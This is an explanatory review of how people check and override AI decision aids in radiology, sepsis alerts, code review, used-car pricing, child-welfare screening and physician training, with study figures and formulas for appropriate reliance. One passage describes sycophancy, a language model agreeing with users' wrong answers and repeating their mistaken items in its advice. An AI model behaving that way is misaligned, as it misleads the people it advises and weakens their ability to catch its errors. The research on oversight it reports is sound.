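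Some of these dismissals were better founded than they sound. One radiologist said she already knew a marked area didn't matter because she had seen the same mass on images from a couple of years before. Others had less evidence behind them. Another radiologist could not understand why the tool had marked certain flecks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her.

The radiologists also did not take reassurance from areas the tool left unmarked. If one was worried about such an area, she could not use the missing mark as a reason to skip a biopsy, so the tool could add work but hardly ever remove any. In one case, a radiologist was worried about an area that the tool had not marked, and the patient returned a week later for more images. A second radiologist judged the area benign from the new images. Relying on the tool might have spared the patient the second visit, but the researchers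 had no long-term results to show whether the area was harmless.

### Guessing which bones the software used

In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of a child's skeleton by comparing one X-ray of the hand with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age. They then calculated whether the result was within the normal range. They considered this fairly easy and had been enthusiastic about the AI tool. Published studies had found that the tool agreed with specialists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases.

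The tool gave an age, such as 6 years 4 months, that roughly matched the radiologist's own estimate only about a third of the time. The radiologists tried to work out how it reached its estimates. One suspected that it used more of the hand than she did. Another said they might disagree with it if it was using the wrist bones, which develop less regularly. A colleague asked whether it was using them at all, and neither knew. A heat map could have shown which areas mattered to the result, but the hospital had not installed the technology, which existed for this algorithm.

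Checking the tool's answer did not get them much further. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She went back to the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate. The tool gave a single number for the whole hand, which did not direct her to anything she had overlooked. The number was also more precise than the textbook standard, which went up in steps of a year. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered much, because two different bone ages can both fall within the normal range. That would explain why the tool often agreed with specialists in the published studies but rarely did in the department.

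### Why only one department changed its mind

The lung radiologists were the only ones who regularly changed their judgments because of the AI. The difference cannot be due to opacity, since none of the tools gave reasons. The researchers also found no important differences in attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors: whether the tool reduces the expert's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how rich her other evidence is. A radiologist can search many images again in a CT scan but only one in an X-ray of a hand. The tools' claims also differed. A circle on a lung scan marked a possible nodule, and a closer look could often settle whether one was there. A symbol on a mammogram marked possibly malignant tissue. The breast radiologists found judging malignancy harder than spotting an abnormality, and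 the images often could not settle it. But the study compares three departments in one well-funded hospital, and they differed in all these ways at once. It therefore cannot show which difference mattered most, or whether the breast radiologists would have checked more marks with ten minutes a case.

It also cannot show that the lung radiologists' reports became more accurate. Adding two nodules to a report may catch a cancer early or send a healthy person for more scans, and the researchers lacked full data on what happened to patients. They warn that experts who routinely change their minds to agree with an AI may end up repeating its errors. The effect on radiologists' time is clearer. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, reports that the tools made routine diagnoses more ambiguous and that radiologists had to weigh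 the extra time against a possible gain in accuracy.

### Sepsis alerts

A sepsis warning is harder to check than a circle on a scan, because the evidence is spread across the patient's body and medical record and changes by the hour. Sepsis also has no single accepted definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree.

In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a system they built for the emergency department at Duke University Hospital. Every hour, a neural network calculates a risk score from each patient's electronic record, without giving reasons. A specialist nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the results on a tablet. When a patient's card turns red for high risk, the nurse phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. A one-page information sheet for staff states that the model's high scores come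 without explanations and should be considered together with other clinical information.

A card turned red at a score of 60%, but only 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct, so the score was not the probability it appeared to be. The nurses soon began opening the patient's chart before phoning, a step the designers had not planned. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described reading the patient's complaint, history, laboratory values, vital signs and medication. She paid most attention to the notes written by emergency staff.

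This is only a partial check because the model calculates its score from many of the same measurements, so a faulty laboratory value could both distort the score and mislead the nurse. The staff's notes are better evidence because they record what people observed, and Sandhu and colleagues do not list them among the model's inputs. The doctor at the bedside has even better evidence because they can see the patient directly.

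Doctors sometimes asked the nurse why the system rated a patient as high risk when the patient did not look septic, and the nurse could not say. Whenever one doctor ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later, so it seemed to the doctor that the cultures "weigh very heavily in the algorithm". This is plausible, and the delay fits a score that updates every hour. But doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, and whatever made the doctor suspicious could have raised the score by itself. Someone who believed this theory might assume the next call was only a response to their own order and not go back to check the patient.

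Sendak and colleagues say that staff may have trusted the model too much early on and then adjusted, but report no measurements of this. By the time of the interviews, the nurses trusted the system more than the doctors did. One doctor recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call, and false alarms caused by lung disease. The nurses had received data on the programme's successes, and several doctors wanted similar feedback on cases they had missed and the system had caught.

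The developers concluded that the doctors' decisions needed explanations but the model's outputs did not. Much of the nurses' work was connecting the outputs to the decisions. A fever and a rising white cell count may justify giving someone antibiotics, though a red card does not, and the nurse could find those signs in the chart without knowing what had turned the card red.

The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed had developed similar habits with a different system, TREWS. They had learned how it behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients. They also relied on colleagues' recommendations and on studies of its accuracy, and one doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled the doctor's own. Above all, they valued being able to examine the patient. They did not think knowing the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

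TREWS did provide some explanation, however. Its page listed the measurements in the model and put a star beside the most important ones. The developers chose these by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians rarely had time to explore such features. The interviews therefore show that busy people made little use of a modest explanation, but they may still have wanted a better one. The hospital also had unusually high and lasting use of the system, and everyone interviewed had used it for at least six months.

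People who have not yet used such a system may ask for more information. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, hospital clinicians interviewed before a sepsis alert was built wanted to know how the model was developed and which factors it used in its predictions. They had no experience with the alert, so information about its design was the best guide available.

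### Running code whose origin is opaque

Programmers can check an AI's output by running it, which doctors cannot do. Suppose an AI agent writes a function that counts the working days between two dates. Even without knowing why the agent wrote it that way, a reviewer can test it on dates for which they know the answer, including some that span a public holiday. If the function gets any of them wrong, the test will fail. The reviewer can also repeat the test after every later change.

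Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and writing them requires knowing the right answers. If an agent writes a function that wrongly treats Saturday as a working day, then writes tests based on the same mistake, the tests will pass. Passing tests also don't show whether other programmers can maintain the code or whether it does what the customer wanted. For these reasons, many companies have a second person read each proposed change before it becomes part of the product.

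Code reviewers now also receive comments written by AI. A comment attached to a specific line is easier to check because, like a circle on a scan, it shows the reviewer where to look. A programmer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) would go to the line and come to their own conclusion, or ask the AI follow-up questions. Only looking at the line verifies the comment, because the AI's answers are more output from the system being checked, though they may direct the programmer to useful evidence.

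The best evidence of what happens to review as AI-written code multiplies comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

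The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

The total number of changes had tripled, so these percentages imply that people commented on roughly two thirds more changes than before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra work received either a quick approval or no human review.

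A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading the code, running the tests and finding nothing wrong. Reviewers also gave AI-written changes some scrutiny. After adjusting for size, these changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults no one has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. People undo a change only when someone notices a problem with it, so a low rate is less reassuring when fewer people are reading the code.

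The company pushed AI hard and placed no limits on its use, so other workplaces may differ. Findings from open-source projects are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes one analysis in which many AI-generated changes received no review. In another, of 278,790 review conversations, people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. He et al. found no such increase.

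*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submitted many changes. Among the contributors who submitted the most, the rate of human review was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. Volume seems to have mattered at least as much as who or what wrote the code.

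Survey respondents who adopt AI to cope with this volume may find it no easier to keep up that same month. *Level Up!* tested whether programmers who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up, and its results do not suggest that AI review removes the problem. Programmers who were already struggling may have been the most likely to adopt it, so the comparison cannot show whether it helped them.

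### Predictions that nobody can check yet

A programmer can test code in seconds, but a prediction about next year can't be checked against the outcome until then. Waiting even a few hours can be a problem when the prediction is meant to prompt early action. Sepsis Watch predicts whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. One nurse complained that doctors did not want to treat patients who still looked stable, even though the purpose was to act before they declined. A doctor who waits for symptoms can verify the alert, but loses the extra treatment time the alert was meant to provide.

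The developers of TREWS deliberately gave up some of that time. At the clinicians' request, they had the system hold back its alerts until there was a sign that an organ was failing, so that a doctor could find evidence for the alert at the bedside. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped clinicians to accept the system. When they asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, the answers included evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later had sepsis. Doctors could use both to judge the system's record, but not to verify the alert for the next patient.

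If a doctor treats a patient early because of a sepsis alert and sepsis never develops, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. The plant operator who shuts down a pump after a warning has the same problem.

A bank employee with a loan applicant's risk score, or a child-welfare worker with a score for a family, cannot check it by examining a patient, as a clinician can, but they can check the data behind it. If the applicant's file contains another person's debts, the score is unreliable however good the model is. They can also ask whether the system was tested on similar cases. The Sepsis Watch information sheet, for example, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. They may also know something relevant that the data omit, such as a job the applicant starts next week. When the file is accurate, the case is ordinary and the worker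 knows nothing extra, the worker can only compare how often the system has been right about similar people with how often they have been right themselves.

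## Deciding when to override, and how well people do it

An operator who compares the system's record with their own nearly has a rule for when to override. The operator can accept right advice, accept wrong advice, override right advice or override wrong advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the right advice and overriding the wrong. No operator manages this every time, because they must decide before they know whether the advice is right, so even a sensible decision can turn out badly.

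### When an override is worth it

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "lesion" and "no lesion", and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let p be the probability that the AI's advice is right in this case, given everything the operator knows. She is right with probability p if she accepts the advice and 1 − p if she overrides it, because overriding means giving the only other answer. She should therefore override only when p is below one half.

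An operator who disagrees with the advice should override it only if her own answer is more likely to be right. Suppose there are two possible answers, the system is right in 75% of cases, the operator is right in 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree in 45. The system will be right in 30 of these (100 × 0.75 × 0.40) and the operator in 15 (100 × 0.25 × 0.60). She should therefore accept the advice unless she is more than 75% sure of her own answer and her confidence is usually justified. When there are more than two possible answers, even advice that is probably wrong may be the best choice, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another.

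Mistakes are rarely equally costly. Let M be the cost of accepting wrong advice and F the cost of overriding right advice. Accepting costs (1 − p) × M on average and overriding costs p × F, so the operator should override when

1 − p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing a cancer is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. If the software leaves a film unmarked, the radiologist should order a scan whenever she sees more than a 10% chance that it has missed something. If it marks a lesion, she should dismiss the mark only when she is more than 90% sure that it is false. She therefore needs much less confidence to override the software when it marks nothing than when it marks a lesion. She can also check further before deciding, but this is worth the time only if the result could change her decision.

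### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to measure an operator's discrimination separately from her readiness to accept. The theory assumes that she feels some degree of suspicion about each output after checking it. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, c, is the level of suspicion at which she starts to override. If she raises it, she accepts more outputs, both right and wrong. To improve her discrimination, she must get better evidence or make better use of what she has.

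*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this theory to people checking AI work. Let H be the share of errors a person corrects and FA the share of correct statements they needlessly change. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Someone who corrects 84% of the erroneous statements and needlessly changes 16% of the correct ones has a d′ of about 2. Changing 40% of both kinds gives a d′ of zero, which is no better than picking statements to change at random.

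The best criterion, β, is the odds that the advice is right multiplied by F/M. The operator should override if her evidence is more than β times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. This restates the override rule as the strength of evidence she needs. If the advice is right 75% of the time and the costs are equal, β is 3. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

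### How car buyers handled AI advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated a used car but did not work in the trade. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. They saw the photographs, specifications, price and AI's advice together. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 12 of each person's 16. Participants received no feedback.

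| Share of all trials | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Overridden | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, correctly in 9.7% and wrongly in 20.8%, so about 32% of their overrides were correct. The advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants caught about 39% of these errors but also rejected 28% of the correct advice. They made the right decision in about 64% of trials, whereas accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. To match that while rejecting as much correct advice, they would have needed to catch 83% of the errors.

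Pooling all the participants' answers gives a d′ of only about 0.3. With discrimination that weak and both kinds of error equally bad, the best policy was to accept nearly all the advice, because a buyer's suspicion was hardly ever strong enough to meet the three-to-one requirement. Without feedback, though, participants had little chance to learn how much better the advice was than their own judgment. The study also had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show whether the AI helped them.

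In the 75% comparison, all mistakes count equally. If accepting wrong advice had been more than about 2.1 times as bad as overriding right advice (20.8 divided by 9.7), the participants' overrides would have done more good than harm.

### More acceptance, little more discrimination

Mishra and colleagues tested whether more information about the AI's answer would help. One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, a third also saw a written explanation, and a fourth also saw the separate verdicts with an explanation for each.

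Participants shown only the AI's verdict were 61.8% accurate, while those shown everything were 66.9% accurate. The second group accepted more of the right advice (77.4% versus 67.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% versus 43.8%). By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38, and the criterion shifted towards accepting, from 0.31 to 0.56. The criterion shift alone would account for about four of the five percentage points gained, so participants did better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The same shift would have made them less accurate if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

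The researchers suggest that the extra information described how the AI reached its answer but gave participants no new evidence about the car. A buyer who learns that both separate verdicts were "reasonable" knows nothing more about the paintwork or mileage. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. The researchers also chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

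Participants nevertheless treated agreement as confirmation. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who could see this accepted 80.0% of the correct advice and caught 25.0% of the errors, compared with 70.8% and 37.5% among those who could not. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed made almost no difference. The explanations did not help participants interpret a disagreement either, because each explained only its own verdict, not why the photographs and the specifications led to different ones.

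In other systems, this kind of disagreement may indicate an error, and people who receive feedback might learn to use it. The figures for errors also come from only 16 listings with wrong advice, eight with agreement and eight without. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can rise without people becoming much better at finding mistakes.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, ignoring or missing evidence against it. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, an undue distrust in which people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes,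 even if it is more accurate than they are.

The same behavior can look like relying on a system too much or too little. The car buyers accepted 61% of the wrong advice, which looks like automation bias, but if wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it were equally bad, they would have done better to accept more. A single mistake doesn't reveal a bias either. An operator with no evidence against a system that is right 75% of the time should accept its advice, even though she will be wrong in a quarter of cases. To show automation bias, a researcher must show that the operator had evidence of the error, or could easily have found it, and did not use it.

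De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as flying and diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where any person or model must sometimes be wrong. Predicting which children are in danger is forecasting, so one might expect the people who do it to distrust a risk score.

### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

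Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Call screeners see a score from 1 to 20 but no explanation for it. In the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, which meant a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

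Some of the early scores shown to screeners were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for families that did have a history. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with what the screeners had done in 11,802 cases.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low but only about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of cases with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They plainly did not follow the score blindly, but they did use it. Once they had the tool, they investigated more of the cases it rated as highest risk and fewer of the rest.

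The screeners could make the right decision without noticing that a score was wrong. They still had the caller's account and the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, so a screener who considered all of this would treat a dangerous case as dangerous whatever its score. The study therefore shows that people can make up for data a system has lost if they can see the data themselves. It is weaker evidence on whether they would notice a bad prediction that the model made from correct data.

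The fault also did not affect cases at random, so the affected cases may have been riskier than others. The same researchers accounted for this in a stricter analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They compared cases with the same recalculated score, adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, and checked whether investigations led to services for the family or a reopened case. They still found evidence that screeners avoided omission errors. Screeners investigated more of the cases with scores that were too low, and those investigations led to further action more often.

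However, the mandatory flags may have misled screeners. They seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases with no flag, and these investigations seemed to lead to further action less often. That pattern would suggest commission errors, but only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, and neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The earlier 57% figure is thus less reassuring than it seems, because screeners followed mistaken flags less often than flags in general, but perhaps still more often than they should have.

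### What the screeners knew

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors at the same hotline, who described information the score left out. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no information about the visit. Some high scores came from repeated reports that the screeners attributed to separated parents retaliating against each other.

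To discount a high score for such a reason, a worker had to guess what had raised it. The county had deliberately told workers little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the entries to get the score they wanted. They learned about it by betting on what a score would be before running the tool and by discussing surprising results with colleagues. Some also reran the tool without a family member and compared the two scores.

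Many of the workers' guesses were right. Repeated reports raised the score, and so did having a very young child in the case. Others were wrong. Workers thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then added new ones to an existing case and saw the score go up.

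Mistakes like these can lead to bad overrides. A screener who thinks the score ignores the allegations may count them twice, because the score already includes them and she adds them again in her own judgment. She has better grounds for an override in the case of the father in jail, because she knows that he has no contact with the child, and she can run the tool without him to see how much he adds to the score.

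A screener may also decide not to investigate even when she believes a high score. The tool predicts removal within two years, whereas the screener is deciding whether the child needs an investigator now. A supervisor described a teenager who skips school and whose family has a long history with the county. The score may correctly reflect that history, but skipping school does not put a 15-year-old in serious danger. Such a decision does not fit neatly into the four outcomes, because a correct prediction does not settle whether to investigate. Some workers also followed high scores against their own judgment because they thought managers were watching how often they overrode the tool, so accepting a score does not prove that a worker believes it.

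The best evidence that this kind of judgment helps children comes from another US county with a similar tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. With the score, the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. The researchers estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone, but the trial did not test that directly.

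The car buyers saw the same photographs and specifications as the AI, and they knew less about cars than the experts who set the right answers. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, which is the most likely reason their departures from the score were more useful. But the studies measured different things, and nobody has calculated what share of the algorithm's errors the social workers caught.

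New staff may not judge as independently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The less experienced workers may have sensibly deferred to the score because they knew less, or they may not have been learning to judge cases without it.

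The screeners' decisions also changed which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the tool acting alone would have sent investigators to 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. Screeners using the tool investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of others. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) also credits the workers with reducing disparities, and quotes one who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a child's safety today. The tool may have helped too. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool narrowed racial gaps in both investigations and removals, although Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap was about the same before and after its introduction. A narrower gap does not by itself show that more individual overrides were correct.

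### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies look only at the final decision. They count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance, much as the car study does. This method credits the advice with decisions that people would have made anyway. For example, a buyer who already thinks a car is overpriced doesn't need to rely on an AI that gives the same verdict.

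Another ten studies ask people for their own answer, show them the advice and let them change their minds. These studies use two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so neither measure is informative alone. The remaining two studies also count cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer, which can show when advice reinforces a person's mistake.

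Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how people handle disagreements with AI across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They could therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer.

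The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in 17 to 18 of the 34 cases, but would have been right in about 21 if they had switched to the AI's answer every time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and rely on AI too little. Asking people to answer first may have contributed to this, because they can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Many operators at work, however, see the AI's output before they have formed a view.

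The researchers propose a procedure in which nobody has to judge the advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if their answers differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When the researchers simulated this with the existing decisions, it was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right but disagreed with it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong. Depending on the task, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Some of the improvement may come simply from having another opinion.

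Measuring one operator's discrimination is harder than measuring a group's, because each person sees few errors. An employer who judged operators on a handful of errors would mostly be measuring luck. A car buyer who caught all four wrong verdicts would have an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the errors caught and one to the total, so four out of four becomes 90%. It also recommends combining the results of several tests.

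A further limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants. Laboratory results on overriding therefore come mostly from people like the car buyers, who had no professional training in the task and no inside knowledge of the case. Seven of the experiments also used a simulated AI.

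## What training adds

Most people in the experiments on overriding first used the AI during the test itself. An employer can prepare operators beforehand, in four main ways. *General AI literacy* courses teach how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. Documentation covers the specific system operators will use. Practice lets them use that system where mistakes do no harm, often with feedback. Explicit rules set out when operators should rely on it and when they should not. A radiology department, for example, could run a course on machine learning, hand out the manual for its lung software, have radiologists try the software on 50 old scans with known results, or tell them to recheck any mark near a pacemaker. Many programmes combine these methods, but the methods can have quite different effects.

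### Doctors with 20 hours of AI literacy

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomized trial after a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

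*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered the diagnoses a physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

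Only half the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, physicians lost about 28 points on each case with wrong advice.

The paper attributes this loss to automation bias. Physicians probably did follow some of the wrong advice, but the comparison may overstate how far it misled them. The other group had correct advice on all six cases, so a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives an idea of how much that help can raise scores. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. This difference is almost exactly the loss per case in the later trial. The participants were different and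 the cases may have been too, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, having less correct advice could explain much of the drop.

Neither trial can show what the training added, because all the participants in both had received it. The earlier paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but it compared trained physicians who had a language model with trained physicians who did not. It also found that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so even trained physicians did not make full use of good advice. In the later trial, training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice.

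Studies of general AI literacy in other groups also find that people learn what the course teaches without necessarily making better decisions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), particularly on understanding AI concepts, but about the same on recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42).

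In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training against sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then submitted final versions. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

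After the second kind of training, the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a participant's wrong item at the same place in the ranking were about a quarter of those in the group given general tips (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the training did not reduce how often participants' wrong items appeared anywhere in the advice, or make the final rankings more accurate. Participants had learned to ask better questions, but they still could not tell which items in the answer repeated their own mistakes.

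### A traffic light for the advice

A second trial gave some trained physicians extra help when they made their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

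The group with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers call them a *nudge*, a change in how people see a choice that leaves them free to decide. But besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light was in effect a second opinion on each case, which gave them evidence they would not otherwise have had. The car buyers who saw more about how their AI had reached its verdict got no such evidence, and they caught no more of its errors.

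The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. Physicians could also come to follow the light as uncritically as the advice, which would be dangerous when all the models make the same mistake.

### Six pages or a practice flight

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared documents about a particular system with practice using it, in a simulated surveillance mission. Sixty people with video game experience each flew one aircraft, while a computer following fixed rules flew another. Each round, the pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map as neutral or hostile. To identify a hostile target's weapon, an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage. The computer's aircraft was sturdier, so it was better suited to the dangerous work. Players could leave it in automatic mode,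 set its priorities or steer it directly.

Before the mission, 20 participants read a six-page document about the computer's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with it. The remaining 20 learned only that the computer would help them search and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

| Preparation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Quiz (out of 3) |
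|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 1275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The mean scores are only 20 points apart, far less than the usual spread within each group. The groups also did not differ reliably on the quiz, which asked what the computer's aircraft would do in three situations (p = 0.37). If all the questions had two possible answers, as the published example does, a person guessing would average 1.5 correct answers. The participants who knew only the commands averaged 1.5, and the others did barely better. But three questions are too few to measure anyone's mental model well.

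One question was whether the aircraft would prioritize a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required at least seven more. Only 45% of those who had read the document answered correctly, about the same as in the practice group. Most participants found the formulas for the aircraft's priorities too complex to use during play. They valued knowing roughly how it chose its path and targets, and that it could survive damage.

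Preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were more likely than the group that knew only the commands to have the computer identify weapons. That group began to do the same in later rounds, and by the last two rounds the three groups' strategies had become similar. Training therefore taught people a few rounds earlier what they could learn from experience. This matters little in a four-minute game, but it could matter a great deal in a job where early mistakes can injure someone.

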